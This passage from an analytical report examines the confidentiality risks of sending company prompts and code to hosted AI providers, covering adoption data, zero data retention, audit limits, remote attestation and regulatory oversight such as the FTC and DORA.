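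Payment records give a more neutral picture. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays invoices, covers more than 85,000 US businesses (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, or about half of the businesses that bought AI. An earlier count by Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, was 16 percent. A business that buys from both avoids depending on one supplier, but a failure at either can expose its material.

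The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that Ramp's index counts who pays, not how much they use. Spending is also an imperfect guide to where the text goes, since open models account for 4 percent of spending in Menlo's figures but 19 percent of usage. A company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock presumably counts as an Anthropic customer, although AWS handles its prompts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could therefore hold large amounts of business material, as could the two leading developers. These business figures don't include employees' personal accounts.

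Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If stored text follows spending, a thief who copied either developer's logs would get mostly code, most of it belonging to a small group of companies.

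### What one failure can reach

The 2025 preservation order covered every OpenAI API customer without zero data retention (ZDR), although none was a party to the lawsuit. Anthropic's June 2026 rule changed the terms for Fable 5 on every platform, so a customer couldn't avoid it by buying through Amazon instead of Google. Spreading purchases across resellers gives little protection against conditions set by the AI developer.

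The more data a provider stores, the more a breach can expose. The 200-developer company from the break-even example sends 260 million tokens each working day, or about 9,000 a second over eight hours. Under 30-day retention, the provider holds about 5.5 billion of the company's tokens at any time. Under ZDR, if each request stays on the provider's machines for 30 seconds, it holds about 270,000 of the company's tokens at a time during the working day.

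| Text available to an intruder | 30-day retention | ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Copies everything once and leaves | 5.5 billion tokens | 270,000 tokens |
| Also reads new requests for one working hour | 5.5 billion | 33 million |
| Also reads new requests for a month | 11 billion | 5.5 billion |

Agents resend the same text many times, so the 5.5 billion stored tokens contain at most about 830 million tokens of distinct text. At ten tokens a line, that is still 83 million lines, far more code than such a company is likely to own. The store would probably hold most of the company's active code several times over.

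Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces what a thief with brief access can take by a factor of about 20,000. It protects much less against an intruder or dishonest administrator who stays and records readable prompts as they arrive. The calculation leaves out exceptions to ZDR, such as OpenAI's 24-hour encrypted cache and anything a classifier has flagged.

### When the provider is also a competitor

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to companies that make coding tools, and they compete with those companies for programmers by selling Claude Code and Codex. Menlo estimates that sales of the AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. The rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. A coding-tool company may therefore have to send its prompts and its customers' code to its largest rival. This is a clear conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence of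 misuse, since an AI developer can use its own product to learn what programmers want.

Antipov (2026) goes further in *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic*, describing founders who trusted Anthropic with their secrets and suddenly found themselves without a product. The account is mocking and second-hand, and a similar product doesn't prove that anyone copied. If the founders explained their plans to Anthropic as a business partner, API data terms may not have protected them, since those terms cover prompts and outputs. A company needs a separate confidentiality agreement before sharing such plans.

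The best-documented case of a host competing with its customers is an older one from online retail. The European Commission investigated whether Amazon used private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business. In December 2022, Amazon made a binding commitment to stop using such data for that purpose, without conceding that it had broken the law. Amazon could use sales figures alone to decide which products to sell, without stealing any secret designs.

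A model provider can learn sensitive information about a customer without reading its prompts. In January 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, warned that a hosted-model company could infer a customer's size and "precise growth trajectories" from its API use. They added that taking business customers' competitively significant information might be an unfair method of competition. Zero data retention (ZDR) wouldn't prevent this kind of inference, because the provider needs usage records for billing.

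Others worry more about knowledge than data. Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, treats providers' acquisition of knowledge as a risk to companies that depend on the most capable models. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, accuses providers of taking customers' ways of thinking and compares this to media companies giving up control of their online advertising space two decades ago. Chavez is a technology investor with a stake in the argument. The comparison is weaker where a contract forbids training, because the provider would need another way to absorb the know-how, such as feedback, usage statistics or joint projects.

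Some customers are already acting on this fear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report of growing "paranoia" over customers' intellectual property. Microsoft restricted Fable 5, reportedly for a similar reason.

### What the usual checks prove

Suppose a provider promises ZDR, but one of its engineers, meaning no harm, turns on a debugging log that writes every prompt to disk for three weeks. The customer's settings page would still show ZDR as active.

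The customer can claim damages under the contract, but only if it learns about the log. The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for others to allow audits, including inspections. A provider with thousands of business customers can't let them all inspect its servers, so it will usually offer an outside auditor's report instead. Contracts commonly limit damages. If the limit were one year's fees, the 200-developer company could recover at most about $314,000 at its Opus rate, and its fraud-detection algorithm may be worth far more.

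The auditor's report is typically a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The provider's management describes its controls, such as who must approve a change to a server, and an accounting firm examines them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests how they worked over a period. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks. Either audit might uncover the debugging log if the auditor sampled that change, but probably months later.

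The scope of an audit report can be narrow. Apple (2026) published a SOC 3 report, the shorter public kind, on its Private Cloud Compute service. The report covers the "provisioning system", presumably the part that prepares servers for use, from May 2025 to April 2026. The criteria are security, processing integrity and confidentiality. The report's title doesn't list privacy, which is a separate criterion. A buyer should check the system, dates and criteria before relying on any such report. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that, as of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its new monitoring design.

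Access logs, such as the one Anthropic keeps of its reviewers, record people who open a conversation through the official tool. If an engineer read the same conversation in a debugging log directly on the server, the access log would not show it. An empty access log is therefore good evidence that the review team did not read a conversation, but weak evidence that nobody else did.

Customers who manage their own encryption keys can test whether a provider's stored conversations depend on a key by withdrawing it and checking whether old conversations become unreadable. The key service can also record each time the provider uses the key, which may reveal unexpected activity. But if the provider also copies conversations into a debugging log that the key doesn't protect, the test would miss that copy.

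A published design lets outside experts look for mistakes and gives the customer a precise description to hold the provider to. The design in the example would accurately describe a system without a debugging log, but the customer couldn't tell from it whether the provider's servers still matched that description. Remote attestation addresses this problem.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation, usually combined with the hardware shielding of confidential computing, lets a user check what software a distant machine is running. Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the aim as making a user's data inaccessible to others. In simplified form, a request works as follows:

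1. Apple publishes the software for each release and enters its measurement in a public log. A measurement is a short code computed from the software, and changing a single character of the software produces a different code.
2. When a server starts, its hardware checks the software and measures it.
3. The server creates an encryption key and keeps the private half in protected hardware. It then signs a statement that contains the public half and the measurement.
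4. The user's device checks that the signature came from genuine hardware and that the measurement is in the public log. If either check fails, the device doesn't send the request to that server.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
6. The server answers and discards the request.

If Apple's engineers added the debugging log to this software, the measurement would change. Devices would not use the server unless Apple published the new version in the public log, where researchers might find the change. Attestation therefore makes it much harder for a company to store prompts secretly, though the company can still write software that stores them. This protection also requires that the published version have no hidden setting that turns logging on.

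An attacker might still try to direct one person's requests to a server he had tampered with. To make it hard to single anyone out, the service also uses anonymous authorization, which lets a server confirm that a request is legitimate without learning whose it is (Mortensen, 2025, *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*).

A user still has to trust, among other things, the hardware and the keys behind its signatures. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's critique, argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned those keys. If Apple makes both the server that signs and the phone that checks the signatures, it could deceive its users with enough determination.

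The later extension of PCC to Google's data centres partly answers this criticism. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the extended system combines Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so a key stolen from one vendor shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to add an altered machine undetected.

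Apple still approves all the software, and its devices do the checking. Researchers receive the finished programs, which are harder to study than source code, and may overlook a flaw. Apple doesn't rely only on confidential computing to stop attacks by people with privileged access, including attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It also planned to phase in the full protections on Google's machines during a summer preview, so early users had fewer protections than the final design includes.

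A company can't run Claude Code on PCC, which serves Apple's own features. But it can rent machines with similar hardware protection, run an open-weight model on them and check the attestation with its own software. It then doesn't have to rely on a provider to check itself, although it still has to trust the chip makers. Attestation is harder for the most capable closed models because of the frequent safety updates that OpenAI's Tetali mentioned. Each update would need an entry in a public log and people willing to inspect it.

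### What regulators can do about a broken promise

In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about their data. Its staff wrote in 2024 that a company hosting models must keep its promises wherever it makes them, including in advertising and online marketplaces. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. By that standard, xAI's unannounced uploads look more like a possible violation than Anthropic's June rule, which the company announced and made customers switch on. The FTC has made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data.

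A provider might also quietly change its terms after collecting data. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports the FTC's view that a company can't collect data under one set of promises and then unilaterally abandon them. The example is 1Health, a genetic-testing company that the FTC accused of expanding who could receive customers' data without telling them.

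The FTC still brings such cases. On March 30, 2026, it accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas of giving users' data to a facial-recognition company despite promises in OkCupid's privacy policies (FTC, 2026). The recipient was Clarifai, an AI company with financial ties to OkCupid's founders, according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing*. The settlement bars the companies from misrepresenting their data practices and imposes ten years of compliance duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*. It included no fine and no general admission of wrongdoing, so it may do little to deter a large provider.

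These cases all concern consumers. The 2024 post extends the same reasoning to business customers, but it is staff guidance, and the FTC would be doing something fairly new if it acted against a provider for misusing a company's source code.

European financial regulators can examine a technology supplier before anything goes wrong. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them designate suppliers as critical to the financial system. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the regulators consider how many important functions depend on a supplier and how easily another could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The lead regulator for each can demand information, inspect the supplier and make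 recommendations.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the companies designated under DORA. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead DORA oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) says only that the law could "eventually" reach them. For now, a bank sends its prompts to a designated company if it buys Claude on Bedrock, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic. Claude in Microsoft Foundry is harder to classify, because Microsoft is designated but Anthropic operates the service.

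DORA is mainly about keeping banks running. Walker (2026) illustrates the problem it addresses in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. An inspector who reviews a provider's security may also help protect confidential prompts, but the bank remains responsible for its own contracts. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' practical control over American suppliers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

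Data protection law covers confidentiality directly, but only for personal data. Under the GDPR, a processor must protect a customer database extract or real names in a test file. The law doesn't cover a fraud-detection algorithm that contains no personal data, so its owner has to rely on the contract and trade secret law.

Other governments may still be able to obtain data stored in Europe. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. US authorities could therefore demand a German company's prompts from an American provider that stores them in Frankfurt. CX Today similarly distinguishes retention from sovereignty, and advises buyers to ask which jurisdictions can reach the infrastructure. Zero data retention (ZDR) helps by leaving fewer old prompts to hand over. Customer-managed keys help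 only if the provider can't use them without the customer.

Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, which is a reason to treat Moonshot's or DeepSeek's hosted service differently from the same company's downloaded weights.

Laws written specifically for the most capable AI models barely address customer confidentiality. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission has been able to demand access to such models since August 2, 2026, and its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to secure the model and its infrastructure, which may protect customers' prompts indirectly. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers whether they trained on users' interactions, but not whether a particular company's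 code was included. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, and its definition of a critical safety incident covers some thefts of model weights but not the theft of customers' prompts.

### Is a large provider safer than the customer's own servers?

For many companies it probably is. Large providers have security teams working around the clock, while the in-house system in the break-even example had one engineer. Many companies already keep their code on GitHub and their email with Microsoft. Sending that code to a model Microsoft runs creates another copy but doesn't require trusting a new company.

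Moving to a shared provider can lower each company's risk of a breach but cause many companies to be breached at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each run their own model and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, 50 of them have their code exposed every year. If they all move to one provider with a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach that exposes everyone, the average falls to 10 a year, but when a breach happens, it exposes the code of all 1,000 companies together.

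A single company can reasonably ignore that difference, since it loses the same code either way, but a banking regulator can't, because it has to deal with all the banks at once. The example assumes the provider's risk stays at 1 percent as customers join, but a store of 1,000 companies' code attracts better attackers than one company's server. A company that uses two such providers for the same code faces a risk of about 2 percent, which matters because many of Ramp's businesses pay both leading developers.

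Providers also have a commercial reason to keep their promises, because customers can leave. The evidence that customers do so is mixed. Microsoft and ARC Prize reacted to Anthropic's retention rule within days, and Anthropic changed it. But the share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, three months after cereblab exposed the uploads by Grok Build. Some of that growth may come from SpaceXAI's purchase of Cursor, and many of the new customers may never have heard of the uploads.

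Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports growing interest in open models among companies that want guaranteed control of their data rather than promises. Open models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, according to Menlo. That is consistent with Forlini's report, but low prices could explain the rise equally well, and they largely explain Airbnb's use of open models.

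The argument that a hosted provider has better security is weakest for a company that competes with that provider, because defences against outside thieves do not keep out the provider's own staff. A coding-tool maker in that position has more reason than most companies to pay for an in-house model, or for rented machines whose software it can check itself.
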